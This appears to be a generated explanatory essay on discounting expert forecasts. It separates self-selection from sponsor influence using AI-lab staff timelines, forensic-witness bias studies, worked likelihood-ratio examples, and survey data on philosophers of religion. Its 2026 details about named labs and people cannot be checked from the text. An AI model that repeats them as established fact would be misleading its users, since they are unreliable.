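# How much to discount sincere but self-selected experts compared with sponsor-influenced ones

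## What separates a selected expert from an influenced one?

People who cannot judge the evidence on a technical question have to rely on experts, and experts often work for someone who gains if others believe them. A doctor testifies for the side that pays her fee. A stock analyst rates a company that is also a client of his bank. Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) raise the same problem, because many of the people who know the most capable AI models best work for the companies that build them. These lab staff expect faster progress than the public does. In a survey reported in *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), 91% of staff at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. How much to discount such a forecast depends partly on how the forecaster came to agree with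 the employer.

Two hypothetical forecasters at the same AI company, Maria and Paul, both say that advanced AI will arrive by 2030. Maria wrote this years before she applied, and she applied because she wanted to work on something that large. Paul had no particular view when the company hired him as an engineer, but two years later he says 2030 too. He may believe it after eating lunch every day with people who do, or he may have noticed that it is what people there are expected to say. An outsider hears the same forecast from both of them, and both may be sincere.

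### Selection, influence and allegiance

Maria is an example of selection, in which people enter a group, or someone picks them for it, because of views they already hold. When the expert makes the choice, as she did, it is self-selection. AI Impacts' undated page *Selection bias from optimistic experts* explains how this could bias AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach some stated level of ability. A person's timeline depends partly on knowledge of AI and partly on largely unrelated things, such as general optimism or a reading of the history of technology. Optimists are more likely to enter the field, so the field is more optimistic than its members' knowledge alone would make it, even though nobody in it has changed their mind. This becomes a problem when forecasts come mostly from people in the field, as they do in surveys of AI researchers. *Artificial General Intelligence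 Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, still lists the effect among the limits of expert surveys, but it cites AI Impacts for the point.

Employers and sponsors also select experts. In American litigation, a lawyer can usually predict what an expert witness will conclude from publications, past cases and word of mouth. Robertson (2014) points out in *The Problem of Biased Experts, and Blinding as a Solution* that a competent lawyer therefore seldom picks an expert at random, but chooses one who either has strong prior views that suit the client or is easy to influence. *Adversarial Bias Among Forensic Psychologists* (2013), a law blog post, describes the purest case of selection, an outlier whose fringe views happen to match what a litigant needs, so nobody has to pressure the witness.

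Something similar could happen in a company without anyone planning it. *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, an online essay, suggests that a firm might drift into hiring people who genuinely believe that whatever is best for the bottom line is the best option. Anthropic does screen for attitudes, though apparently with the opposite aim. According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, every candidate goes through a culture interview, and one applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. The interview screens for values, not timelines. It is also an imperfect screen, since some candidates pay thousands of dollars for interview coaching and can presumably learn what to answer.

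Selection continues after hiring, because people leave. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, quit in September 2026 over safety concerns, and *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) places him among the protesters outside the company's headquarters two months later. Any later poll of Anthropic staff will leave him out, so staff will appear slightly more unanimous than if he had stayed.

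Paul's case is one of influence, which is a change in what an expert believes or reports caused by a post, payment or sponsor. The lunches influenced Paul's belief if they changed his mind, but only his report if he privately expects 2040 and says 2030. Lawyers have long made this distinction. In *Expert Witnesses, Adversarial Bias, and the (Partial) Failure of the Daubert Revolution*, Bernstein (2007) separated the conscious bias of "hired guns" from the unconscious bias of other paid experts, and both from the selection bias that arises when lawyers shop around for experts.

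Pressure on what people report doesn't necessarily favour short timelines. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey about when digital minds might arrive, respondents also guessed how their own group would answer. AI research and policy experts guessed, on average, that their group's median would be 32%, but it was 50%. One proposed explanation is that social or professional pressure keeps people quiet about short timelines, so each thinks the view is rarer than it is. Another is that the survey attracted people who already expected short timelines. The eighteen-point gap is consistent with both explanations, so it can't by itself show whether influence or selection is responsible.

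For an attachment of unknown origin there is the word allegiance: an expert's attachment to a side, a theory or a treatment, whatever produced it. Maria and Paul both have it. (Court researchers use "adversarial allegiance" more narrowly, for experts' tendency to reach conclusions that favour the side that retained them.)

### Would the same person say the same without the post?

This counterfactual question is the test that separates the two. Without the job, Maria would still say 2030. Paul would not.

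We cannot observe what Paul would think if he had taken a different job. Real court cases do not help much, because lawyers seek out experts who already lean their way. The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* gives this as the reason for running an experiment instead. *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2013) reports that experiment, in which 108 experts received the same case files and were misled about which side was paying. Their scores moved towards the supposed client. Nobody can assign jobs at AI companies in this way, so the next best evidence is a record of an expert's views from before the job. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, had published many of his core views on AI before he moved from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy to Anthropic in November 2025. In *leaving open philanthropy going to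 anthropic* (2025), he counts this as some protection against the company's distorting them. Outsiders can also compare his later statements with what he published before.

Asking the experts themselves is much less useful. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, Murrie remarks that most expert witnesses believe they work objectively. When he and Boccaccini sent participants their own scores, the participants still did not think the result applied to them. In Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, Murrie recalls that public-sector experts suspected private practitioners, older experts suspected younger ones, and newcomers suspected veterans. So Paul's sincere assurance that the job has not affected him is weak evidence that it hasn't. Maria's assurance would be just as weak if she had no old essay to show.

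The test detects changes in an expert's view but not whether those changes are errors, which matters a good deal for AI. Paul may have moved to 2030 because he has spent two years looking at models that the public has not seen. The job caused that change, so it counts as influence by the definition above, but it is the sort of influence we would want an expert to have. Carlsmith makes roughly this point about himself. He plans to stay in touch with people who disagree, but declines to promise that nothing he learns at Anthropic will bring him closer to his colleagues' views. We would like to know whether Paul would have moved towards 2030 even if the results inside the company had been disappointing.

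An expert can be partly selected and partly influenced. McAuliff and Arter, in *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed*, had 100 experts on witness suggestibility review a police interview with a child, and varied the interview's quality and which side had supposedly retained them. The experts were more willing to testify for whichever side the interview supported. Their planned testimony also tilted towards the retaining side, but only when the interview was less suggestive.

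Robertson's proposed remedy for the courts shows that selection and influence are separate defects, since it needs a separate device for each. An intermediary picks a competent expert at random from a list, which addresses selection. The expert then gives an opinion without knowing which side asked for it, which addresses influence. Both are needed, because a randomly chosen expert who knows the client can still be swayed, and blinding doesn't change the opinion of an expert whom the lawyer chose for his known views.

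### Correction and down-weighting

"Discounting" a forecast can mean correcting it or down-weighting it. Correction moves the forecast to offset an expected bias. Down-weighting leaves the forecast unchanged but gives it less weight, because its error is large, uncertain or shared with other forecasts. If a bathroom scale always reads two kilograms heavy, it needs only correction, since subtracting two gives the right weight. If its readings instead jump about by two kilograms in either direction, there is no consistent error to subtract, so they need only down-weighting.

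Dates work the same way. Write a forecast as

forecast = true date + lean + scatter,

where the lean is the forecaster's systematic tendency and the scatter is ordinary error, with a typical size of, say, five years. If Maria is known to lean exactly five years early, add five years to her date and use it at full weight. Now suppose instead that Paul's lean could go either way, with a typical size of five years and an average of zero. No shift is called for. But his total error variance (the square of the typical error) is now 25 + 25 = 50 where it would otherwise have been 25, and the usual rule for combining independent estimates weights each by one over its variance. Paul gets half the weight he would have had.

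Most real cases call for both shifting a forecast and giving it less weight, because the size of the bias is itself a guess. To correct for selection, AI Impacts tried to measure its effect in old collections of predictions. People working directly on human-level general AI gave dates about two decades earlier than other AI researchers did. AI Impacts treated gaps like this as a probable upper limit on the bias, but conceded that expertise might explain the difference. If the early group simply knew more, moving its forecasts two decades later would throw away the best information in the collection. Someone who compromises by shifting those forecasts ten years should also give them less weight, because the right shift might have been zero or twenty. Both adjustments are less justified when a forecast follows from an explicit procedure that outsiders can check, because optimism then has less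 personal judgment to influence.

### Soon or late

A simple example can show how much evidence a report provides. Suppose the truth is either "soon" (advanced AI by 2030) or "late". Each expert has private evidence that points the right way 80% of the time, and an honest expert reports whatever it points to. She therefore says "soon" with probability 0.8 if the truth is "soon" and 0.2 if it is "late".

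The likelihood ratio of a report is how many times more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. Here it is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. A listener updates by multiplying their prior odds by this ratio. One who started at even odds goes to 4 to 1, or 80%. A sceptic who started at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, goes to 4 to 9, or about 31%. They still disagree, though both gave the same evidence the same weight. If a spokesman says "soon" whatever his evidence, his report has a ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's odds.

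With more than one expert, it matters whether they make the same mistakes. Reports are conditionally independent if, once the truth is fixed, knowing one expert's report does not help to predict another's. Honest experts tend to agree because they are all tracking the same truth, and conditional independence requires that nothing else makes them agree. When it holds, the likelihood ratios multiply. Two honest reports of "soon" give 4 × 4 = 16, which takes even odds to about 94%. If the second expert copied the first, the ratio stays at 4. For colleagues who read the same internal results and discuss them with each other, the ratio is probably between 4 and 16.

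In these terms, influence changes how a given expert's report depends on the truth, by changing her 0.8 and 0.2. Selection changes which experts report, and it can do so without changing how any of them reads her evidence.

The 80% figure is an assumption. Robertson observes that for most expert opinion, such as a physician's view on whether a colleague met the standard of care, there are no reference cases from which to compute an error rate. The problem is worse for opinions about the arrival of advanced AI, which happens only once.

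### Staff who are both

Real lab staff are rarely just a Maria or a Paul. Nolan writes that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, so they already had strong views about where AI was heading. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, says that many of the company's hires joined because of some responsible practice it was known for. Both are examples of selection. But the company sold shares to the public in November 2026, and Fore (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* that the average employee's stake was worth more than $40 million at the initial price of $83. By the end of the month the shares stood at about $105. Someone who joined out of conviction now also has a fortune that depends on the company's prospects.

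Selection and influence may reinforce each other. In *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, Neal (2016) found that forensic psychologists' views on the death penalty predicted which side they would be willing to work for. Neal suggested that an expert who arrives partial may then become more so by absorbing the retaining lawyer's theory of the case. This is plausible, but Neal asked only about willingness to take cases and did not test whether the two effects add up in the same people.

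Carlsmith's account of his own move separates selection from influence better than most. He chose Anthropic over competitors partly because its attitudes to safety were closer to his own. He then lists ways the job might influence him: an echo chamber could shift his beliefs, the company could restrict what he says in public, and salary and equity could make him less inclined to push against its commercial interests. He negotiated terms under which he needs sign-off only for writing specifically about his work there. He has no comparable fix for the financial incentives, and he acknowledges a continuing risk.

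For people like this, the counterfactual test settles only part of the question. Suppose Maria wrote an essay before she applied for her job, putting the chance of advanced AI by 2030 at 60%, and now puts it at 90%. The original 60% passes the test. The increase of 30 percentage points came after the job gave her both shares and a close view of unreleased models, and her old essay can't show how much of it is due to each.

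## What does a forecast tell us when its author joined because they believed it?

The 60% in Maria's old essay is her own opinion, uninfluenced by any employer, but it can still mislead an outsider. If only people who expect advanced AI soon want to work at her company, anyone who asks its staff will hear "soon" even if most of the field disagrees. How much to discount her forecast for this depends on who joined and how the outsider came across her.

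### The staff list and the whole field

Suppose again that each expert's evidence points the right way 80% of the time and that everyone reports it honestly. Of the 100 people in the field, everyone whose evidence points to "soon" joins the company, and nobody else does. Then every member says "soon" whether the truth is "soon" or "late", because the people with "late" evidence all work elsewhere. The likelihood ratio of a member's report is therefore 1 / 1 = 1. Although nobody in the company has lied or reasoned badly, an outsider learns nothing from one member's answer, and interviewing ten more doesn't help.

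The outsider would learn more by asking how many people joined. About 80 of the 100 will have joined if the truth is "soon", and about 20 if it is "late", so the number nearly settles the question. It helps even in a field of ten. If six have joined, there are six pieces of evidence for "soon" and four for "late", and as long as the ten people's errors are independent, the likelihood ratio is 4⁶ / 4⁴ = 16 in favor of "soon".

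In practice a company's headcount mostly reflects its budget. The informative figure would be the share of the field who would take a job there if they could get one, and outsiders seldom know it. People who join for other reasons, such as pay, also muddy it. Oddly enough, a company that pays very well should suffer less from this kind of selection, since it attracts people who would have come whatever they believed. (It may well suffer more from influence.)

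In practice, some people with "late" evidence join and some with "soon" evidence don't. Suppose that each person's evidence is right 80% of the time, and that 90% of those with "soon" evidence join, as do 30% of the others. If the truth is "soon", 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of people have "soon" evidence and join, and 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% have "late" evidence and join, so 72 out of 78 members, or 92%, say "soon". If the truth is "late", the figures are 18% and 24%, so 18 out of 42 members, or 43%, say "soon". A member is therefore 0.92 / 0.43, or about 2.2, times as likely to say "soon" if the truth is "soon" than if it is "late". Hearing "soon" from a member moves someone from even odds to 68%, while hearing it from an unselected expert would move them to 80%.

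A member who says "late", on the other hand, deserves more weight than usual. Only 8% of members say it if the truth is "soon", compared with 57% if the truth is "late", so the report favours "late" by about 7.4 to 1 instead of the ordinary 4 to 1. A flat discount on everything the staff say would therefore be a mistake, because it would also reduce the weight given to reports that selection has made more informative.

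Now suppose the outsider picks a name at random from a list of everyone in the field, rather than from the company, and draws Maria, who is a member and says "soon". The chance of drawing a member with "soon" evidence is 72% if the truth is "soon" and 18% if it is "late", so the ratio is 0.72 / 0.18 = 4. Her report again counts in full, even though she has said the same thing.

How much Maria's forecast of "soon" tells an outsider depends partly on the list her name was drawn from, which survey designers call the sampling frame. An outsider who draws from the whole field might have drawn a non-member, so Maria's membership is itself evidence. Members make up 78% of the field if the truth is "soon" and 42% if it is "late", a ratio of about 1.86. Multiplying that by 2.15, the ratio for a "soon" from a known member, gives 4. An outsider who draws from the staff list would always find a member,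 so only the 2.15 applies.

Someone who read her old essay when it came out, among whatever else the field was publishing, got a report worth 4 and doesn't need to discount it when she later takes the job. The essay is weaker evidence for someone who found it on the company's website, because the company presumably wouldn't have linked to it if she had forecast 2060.

AI Impacts makes the same point about forecasts of AI in general. Sorting people into groups by their optimism skews the published predictions only when some groups make more of them than others. In its collection, which is now old, 80% of the surveys targeted AI researchers or the subset working on human-level general AI. Those two groups also made 29 of the 41 individual predictions it had recorded since 2000, so an average of the collection would mostly reflect the views of people working in the field.

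### Dates

Forecasters usually give dates, and the same thing happens to dates. Suppose that forecasts in the field follow a bell curve centred on 2045 with a spread (standard deviation) of 10 years, and that everyone whose forecast is earlier than 2035 joins the company. The cut-off is one spread below the centre, so about 16% of the field joins. Their average is

2045 − 10 × (0.242 / 0.159) ≈ 2030,

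where 0.242 is the height of the standard bell curve at the cut-off and 0.159 is the share of the curve below it. The members' forecasts also lie closer together than the field's, with a spread of about 4.5 years instead of 10. In a field of 1,000 people, 159 would join, and a poll of all 159 would give an average of 2030 with a standard error of about four months. It would look very precise, and it would be fifteen years earlier than the field's average.

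An outsider who has the whole field's forecasts can use their average, 2045, without correcting for self-selection, because it already includes the members. Someone who knows only the members' forecasts and the share of the field who joined can do nearly as well. If 16% joined and the field's forecasts follow a bell curve, the cut-off for joining is one spread below the field's centre. The members' spread is then about 0.45 of the field's, so the field's spread is 10 years. The field's centre is about 1.5 spreads, or 15 years, later than the members' average, which again gives 2045.

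The outsider can't work out the whole field's average forecast from the members' forecasts without knowing something about the people who stayed out. In the example, 841 people stayed out, and their average forecast is about 2048. Suppose that in a different field only 159 people stayed out and their average is 2040, which makes the average for the whole field 2035. The members and their forecasts could be the same in both fields, so the outsider couldn't tell which field they came from by polling them, however large or honest the poll.

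The members' average also barely responds when opinion in the wider field changes. Suppose the centre of the field moved from 2045 to 2055, with the same spread and the same cut-off. The members' average would move only from about 2030 to about 2031, while membership would fall from 16% of the field to about 2%. For the same reason, a member's forecast, once corrected to be fifteen years later, carries only about a fifth as much information about the field's centre as a random colleague's, even if the outsider knows the spread and the cut-off exactly. So when selection is strong, the outsider should give members' forecasts less weight as well as correct them.

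### Evidence or temperament

All of this assumes that people joined because of their evidence. AI Impacts is worried about selection on temperament, which works differently.

Suppose that only optimists join. An optimist says "soon" whenever her evidence does, and also half the time when it doesn't. She then says "soon" with probability 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9 if the truth is "soon" and 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 if it is "late", which is a ratio of 1.5. (Her "late" is still worth 4, since she only says it when her evidence does.)

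Unlike with Maria, finding her on a list of the whole field doesn't bring the ratio back to 4. Her joining had nothing to do with evidence, so it adds no information, and she is just as optimistic wherever the outsider finds her. The share of the field that joined doesn't help either. If 80% joined, that would only mean that the field has many optimists.

Sampling the whole field does help with averages, because it brings in the pessimists. AI Impacts expects the people who stayed out to be somewhat too pessimistic, but thinks that most of the bias lies in the groups that optimists selected themselves into, because those groups are much smaller. (If a tenth of a population leaves and is ten years too early, the other nine tenths need be only about one year too late to balance it.)

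Most people presumably join because of both general optimism and specific evidence, and an outsider who sees only their forecast dates can't separate the two. Asking lab staff about fusion power and Mars landings might help. Someone who expects advanced AI by 2030 out of temperament should expect those early too, while someone persuaded by a particular experimental result has no reason to.

### What selection leaves alone

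Selection depends on what people believed when they joined, not on evidence they saw later, so an honest report of that later evidence keeps its full value regardless of why they joined. Maria went from 60% to 90%, which multiplied her odds by 6, from 1.5 to 9. If she weighed the new evidence well, an outsider can apply the same factor to their own odds. A sceptic at 10% would go from odds of 1 to 9 to odds of 6 to 9, or 40%, without accepting her original 60%. This calculation deals only with selection, so it can't show whether her shares influenced the factor of 6. Colleagues who saw the same results don't each add another factor of 6.

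Tracking the same members' forecasts over time is another way to check their early dates. People who joined because their forecasts were before 2035 are there partly because the evidence they had seen happened to err on the early side. New evidence shouldn't share that error, so if the field's 2045 is about right, members' forecasts should tend to move later over the years. If they stay the same or move earlier, the selection of who joined can't explain it. Comparing one year's staff poll with the next doesn't work, because it mixes changes of mind with hiring and resignations.

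Resignations also matter because, if everyone who becomes convinced of "late" leaves, only the views of the people who left will reflect the new evidence. An outsider would need to ask why they left, because a resignation over safety, like Jacob Coxon's from Anthropic, is not evidence that the person believes "late".

Self-selection doesn't weaken an argument either, if outsiders can check it. A good argument that training methods will keep improving is just as good when Maria makes it. But self-selection does distort the number of arguments on each side, because a group of people who expect "soon" will produce many arguments for "soon" and few for "late" whatever the truth is. Someone who wants the best case for "late" probably has to look outside that group.

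### "You only believe that because you work there"

An outsider might put the complaint to Maria directly. Philosophers disagree about whether such a remark should worry the person who hears it, and much of the argument is about a story G. A. Cohen told about himself. In 1961 Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school. He later noticed that Oxford students of his generation tended to accept a sharp distinction between statements that are true by meaning alone ("bachelors are unmarried") and statements that are true because of how the world is. Harvard students tended to reject it, though both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen accepted the distinction, apparently because he had gone to Oxford, which is no reason to think it sound.

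White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, points out that the cause of a belief is often also a good ground for it. Someone may believe that Tom's baby is a boy because they remember that his name is Owen. So a belief isn't discredited just because something caused it. Where the cause is not a ground, as with Cohen, White thinks that any force the worry has comes from disagreement. Cohen should be troubled that able people at Harvard reject the distinction, but how he ended up at Oxford gives him no further reason for doubt. On this view, once we know how many well-informed people say 2030 and how many say 2045, their personal histories are irrelevant.

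In *Irrelevant Influences*, Vavova (2016) defines an irrelevant influence on someone's belief as a factor that has influenced the belief but doesn't bear on whether it is true. She argues, against White, that such an influence can be worrying even when nobody disagrees. If a dictator has brainwashed the whole population, the lack of dissent is not reassuring. She also rejects Ronald Dworkin's suggestion that people with good reasons for their beliefs can just count their upbringing as luck. By that rule, someone who learned that a hypnotist had made her believe that Portland is the capital of Maine could ignore that discovery.

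Vavova draws her own principle from an imaginary experiment. You watch a short video, read some data on pet therapy for elderly patients, and go home convinced that it works. Then the experimenters email to say that half the participants saw a video with subliminal cues that made them misread the data, and they won't tell you which half you were in. You can't reply that pet therapy does work, that you believe it works, and that you must therefore have been in the lucky half. There is a 50% chance that your judgment was distorted, and you have to assess that chance without relying on your belief or on the arguments that led you to it. To the extent that this independent assessment gives you good reason to think you are mistaken, Vavova says, you must revise your confidence as far as you can.

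The qualifier "as far as you can" is needed because correcting for an influence requires knowing how it acted. Someone who learns only that something may have distorted her forecast can give the forecast less weight but can't correct it.

In *Lucky to be rational*, Elga (2008) had proposed the narrower test of whether the irrelevant factor put you at risk of breaking your own standards of reasoning. A pilot who calculates that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii, and then notices that she is high enough to be short of oxygen, should doubt the calculation even if it is perfect, because lack of oxygen makes bad reasoning feel fine. Cohen should likewise doubt himself if Oxford taught the same standards as Harvard but made its students too ready to accept what the local professors said. But if Oxford taught different standards and he applied them faultlessly, Elga thinks learning this should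 not lower his confidence at all.

This seems to be where Elga and Vavova really differ. Vavova notes that Cohen thought the two schools equally good at training philosophers. Yet they produce opposite opinions, so at least one must be misleading its students, and Cohen has no independent reason to think it is the one he didn't attend. Elga anticipates this argument and says that it moves from "I have no independent reason to think I was lucky" to "I have no good reason to think so". Anyone who allows that move, he says, must also accept general scepticism, since nobody has independent reason to think that their whole way of reasoning is sound. Vavova answers that Cohen has evidence that error is likely, whereas the general sceptic only raises the possibility of error.

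Elga concedes that if you learned that a coin toss last night decided whether someone put your brain in a vat, you should be seriously unsure whether you are in one. But he thinks perception is special, because we can step back from what we see and recalibrate it, as we do with a car's wing mirror. We can't always do that with our all-things-considered judgment. He imagines a woman, Jill, whose parents tossed a coin to decide whether to give her a treatment that makes arguments for God seem more persuasive. She can learn and accept this and still reasonably end up with a firm view about God. Elga argues that if she couldn't, no reasonable person could ever learn that a coin toss had shaped her judgment.

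Vavova's view seems more convincing for forecasts. A forecaster can usually check her judgment against something else, such as her past record or the views of people who took other jobs. An outsider, unlike Jill, isn't committed to Maria's standards, so they can treat her judgment much as they would the wing mirror and ask how far off it tends to be.

Yarandi adds a middle option in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*. In what he calls gray cases, learning where a belief came from gives someone good reason to investigate it, but not enough reason to drop it.

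None of this gives Maria much reason to doubt her forecast. Paul may believe his only because he works at the company, but Maria works there because she believes hers. An outsider could truthfully tell her, "I am only hearing this from you because you believe it." That is a reason for the outsider to discount her report, but Maria needn't lower her own 60%, because she can see the evidence behind it and didn't get it by consulting the company's staff. The two of them can know all the same facts about who joined the company and still be right to treat her forecast differently. She should be careful about relying on her colleagues' agreement, though, since it is worth as little to her as it is to the outsider.

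### Philosophers of religion

Philosophy of religion is a good place to test this, because its specialists disagree sharply with their neighbours and researchers have asked them which came first, the belief or the job. The main source on philosophers' opinions is the PhilPapers survey, which David Bourget and David Chalmers ran in 2009 and again in 2020. Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, describe emailing every member of a defined target group, with reminders after about 10 and 20 days, so the survey has a proper sampling frame. Its summary site, *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, covers 1,785 philosophers. About 67% of them accept or lean towards atheism, according to the online essay *Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?*

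Most philosophers of religion are theists, while most other philosophers are not. De Cruz (2018), in *Religious beliefs and philosophical views*, collects the earlier figures. In the 2009 PhilPapers survey, 72.3% of philosophers of religion were theists, compared with 11.6% of other philosophers, though the sample included only 47 specialists. A later survey with 271 specialists found 73.1% against 23.9%, and another with 119 found 60.5% against 15%.

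*Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?* argues that if any philosophers are experts on God, philosophers of religion are, so the wider profession's atheism shows little. This would be a strong point if the specialists had started out with the same views as other philosophers and become theists as they studied the arguments. If they were already theists, their agreement is more like that of employees who all say "soon" at a company they joined because they believed it.

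De Cruz surveyed 139 philosophers of religion to find out what had shaped their views. When she asked why they had chosen the field, 43.9% mentioned a religious upbringing, identity or experience, and 33.1% mentioned philosophical interest. She also asked whether their beliefs had changed. Of the 85 theists, 11 had once been atheists or agnostics. Of the 33 atheists and agnostics, 12 had once been believers. Her counts can be rearranged to show where these 118 people started:

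| | Theist now | Atheist or agnostic now | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believer before | 74 | 12 | 86 |
| Non-believer before | 11 | 21 | 32 |
| Total | 85 | 33 | 118 |

So 86 of them were believers before and 85 are theists now. Changes of mind within the group nearly cancel out, and the theist majority was there from the start. This is an unusually clear case of selection. The selection is mostly on background, which is closer to temperament than to evidence, so the large share of theists in the field is weak evidence that God exists.

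If selection acts mainly on where people start, their changes of mind should be more informative than the majority view, but they are hard to interpret. De Cruz points out that a larger proportion of the atheists and agnostics than of the theists had switched sides, and attributes this to the field attracting people with a religious background. Grouping people by their original view reverses the pattern, as only 12 of the 86 believers (14%) lost their belief while 11 of the 32 non-believers (34%) gained one. This doesn't necessarily mean that the arguments favour God, because De Cruz could only survey people who were in the field at the time of the survey. Believers who lost their faith may have moved to another specialism, and some former non-believers may have entered the field because they had converted. Either would produce the same difference in rates even if the arguments had no effect.

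Her data have other weaknesses. She recruited through a mailing list and blogs, so her respondents had chosen to take the survey as well as to enter the field. They reported their past beliefs from memory, and some of the changes came before they specialised, often when they were undergraduates. Following graduate students from before they chose a specialism would provide much better evidence.

De Cruz then applies Vavova's principle to a Christian who realises that his upbringing drew him to the subject. She concludes that this alone gives him no reason to revise his views, unless Christians turn out to be worse at philosophy. This matches Maria's position. But De Cruz warns him that a philosopher surrounded by like-minded people may assume the whole profession agrees with him.

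Selection can explain why most philosophers of religion are theists, but it can't so easily explain how they argue. Draper and Nichols (2013), in *Diagnosing bias in philosophy of religion*, observe that a theist could consistently admit that terrible suffering is strong evidence against God and hold that other evidence outweighs it. They say such admissions almost never occur. If the field had selected people only for their overall conclusion, many of them should be willing to make such admissions, so partisan habit or selection for people who are certain probably also plays a part. De Cruz also cites experiments in which theists rated arguments for God more highly and atheists rated arguments against God more highly. Mizrahi (2019), in *If analytic philosophy of religion is sick, can it be cured?*, responds to the concern about confirmation bias by proposing that the field restructure how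 it evaluates arguments.

De Cruz is less worried about prejudice, because only 18% of her respondents reported little or no change in their beliefs. This is not very reassuring, since another 16.5% said their views had become better grounded or more sophisticated, and people with confirmation bias would feel the same way.

She worries more about the range of views that nobody in the field holds. Of her 85 theists, 80 were Christian, four were Jewish and one was Muslim, and the published work deals mainly with Christian theism, a generic theism, and atheism. She thinks philosophers of religion have barely examined most of the alternatives, and that this gives them more reason to doubt their conclusions than self-selection does. Outsiders also find this problem harder to correct for. If they know that the field over-represents Christians, they can give its atheists more weight, but reweighting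 the answers cannot recover a position that none of the respondents defends.

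## What does a forecast tell us when a sponsor had reason to bend it?

Unlike Maria, who believed in 2030 before she took the job, Paul says 2030 because of the job. Suppose that Paul's evidence, like everyone's in the example, is right 80% of the time, but his employer gets him to say "soon" in half of his reports regardless of the evidence. In the other half, he reports what his evidence shows. If the truth is "soon", he says so with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. If the truth is "late", he still says "soon" with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. His "soon" therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, compared with 4 for an honest expert. It moves an outsider from even odds to 60%, while an honest expert's "soon" would move them to 80%.

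His "late" loses nothing. He says it only when he is reporting honestly and his evidence points that way, which has a probability of 0.1 if the truth is "soon" and 0.4 if it is "late". That favours "late" by 4 to 1, exactly as an honest expert's report would. The same holds however many reports the sponsor controls, as long as it isn't all of them:

| Share of reports the sponsor controls | "Soon" favours "soon" by | "Late" favours "late" by | Chance that he says "late" if it is true |
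|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 10% | 2.9 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 72% |
| 25% | 2.1 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 60% |
| 50% | 1.5 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 40% |
| 90% | 1.07 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 8% |

Even a little influence weakens a forecast considerably. A sponsor who controls only one report in ten lowers "soon" from 4 to 2.9. The economics paper *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* studies much the same set-up, in which a political leader sometimes replaces a central bank's official report with a message of the leader's choice, and a firm must decide how much to invest without knowing whether this has happened.

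The temperamental optimist, who says "soon" half the time when her evidence doesn't support it, has the same probabilities of saying "soon" as Paul, 0.9 and 0.6. An outsider who hears a single report therefore doesn't need to know whether Paul is sincere. Paul's "soon" is still stronger evidence than a "soon" from a company that everyone with "soon" evidence joins and nobody else does. The likelihood ratio there was 1 even without pressure on the staff.

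### Reports the sponsor won't like

Paul's forecast of "late" shouldn't be discounted the way his "soon" should, but it deserves no extra credit either, even though people tend to give extra credit to someone who speaks against their own interest.

An unwelcome report can do more than this if the sponsor controls some people completely and leaves others alone. Suppose that half the staff are spokesmen who always give the convenient answer, the other half are honest, and outsiders can't tell which is which. The first "soon" from any of them is again worth 1.5. But if Paul has ever given an inconvenient answer, he isn't a spokesman, and his "soon" is worth the full 4. Suppose instead that he has given the convenient answer to five separate questions, and that an honest person was equally likely to answer each one either way. An honest person then had a 1 in 32 chance of giving all five convenient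 answers, so the odds that Paul is a spokesman are now 32 to 1, and his next "soon" is worth about 1.02.

A clever spokesman knows this too, and will concede something. *Strategic Argumentation*, a study of experts who choose which checkable arguments to reveal, finds that a biased expert exaggerates in favour of the option they prefer but doesn't suppress all the unfavourable information. So the size of the concession matters. An AI researcher who says that the latest training run was a disappointment has conceded much more than one who admits that current models still make silly mistakes.

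Outsiders also can't always tell which answer the sponsor wants. A lab might prefer "soon" to please investors or "late" to keep regulators away. If an outsider thinks the lab is equally likely to push either way, the probability of a "soon" report is 0.65 if "soon" is true and 0.35 if it is false, a ratio of about 1.9. A "late" report is equally strong evidence in the other direction. The outsider then can't identify any report as going against the lab's interest, which was the only kind that kept its full value as evidence.

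### Subtracting a bias

When a sponsor biases a forecast of a date, not knowing the size or direction of the bias can do more harm than the bias itself. An outsider can subtract a known bias, but an uncertain one adds its variance to that of the ordinary error, which again has a typical size of five years. Suppose one company always makes its staff's forecasts exactly ten years too early, while at another the pressure could shift them in either direction, typically by ten years. The first company's forecasts keep their full weight once the outsider adds ten years. At the second, the variance rises from 25 to 125, so a forecast deserves only a fifth of the weight.

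Most cases fall in between. If the bias is ten years, give or take three, the outsider should still add ten, but the variance is 25 + 9 = 34, so Paul's forecast gets about three quarters of the weight of an unbiased expert's. His past forecasts can help estimate the bias. If outsiders know the outcome of one of them, correcting by its error gives him half the weight of an unbiased expert, because that error was partly chance. With four such forecasts he would have 80%. This assumes that the pressure on him hasn't changed, which is doubtful for someone whose shares have just become worth millions. The value of the shares suggests the direction of the bias, but not its size.

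### When the forecaster expects the correction

Subtracting a known error works on a bathroom scale because the reading doesn't depend on whether anyone subtracts. Paul's forecast might, if he knows that readers will discount it. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied an informed sender who chooses what to say to a receiver who knows the sender's motives and acts on the message. They found that the sender in effect reports only which of several intervals the truth lies in.

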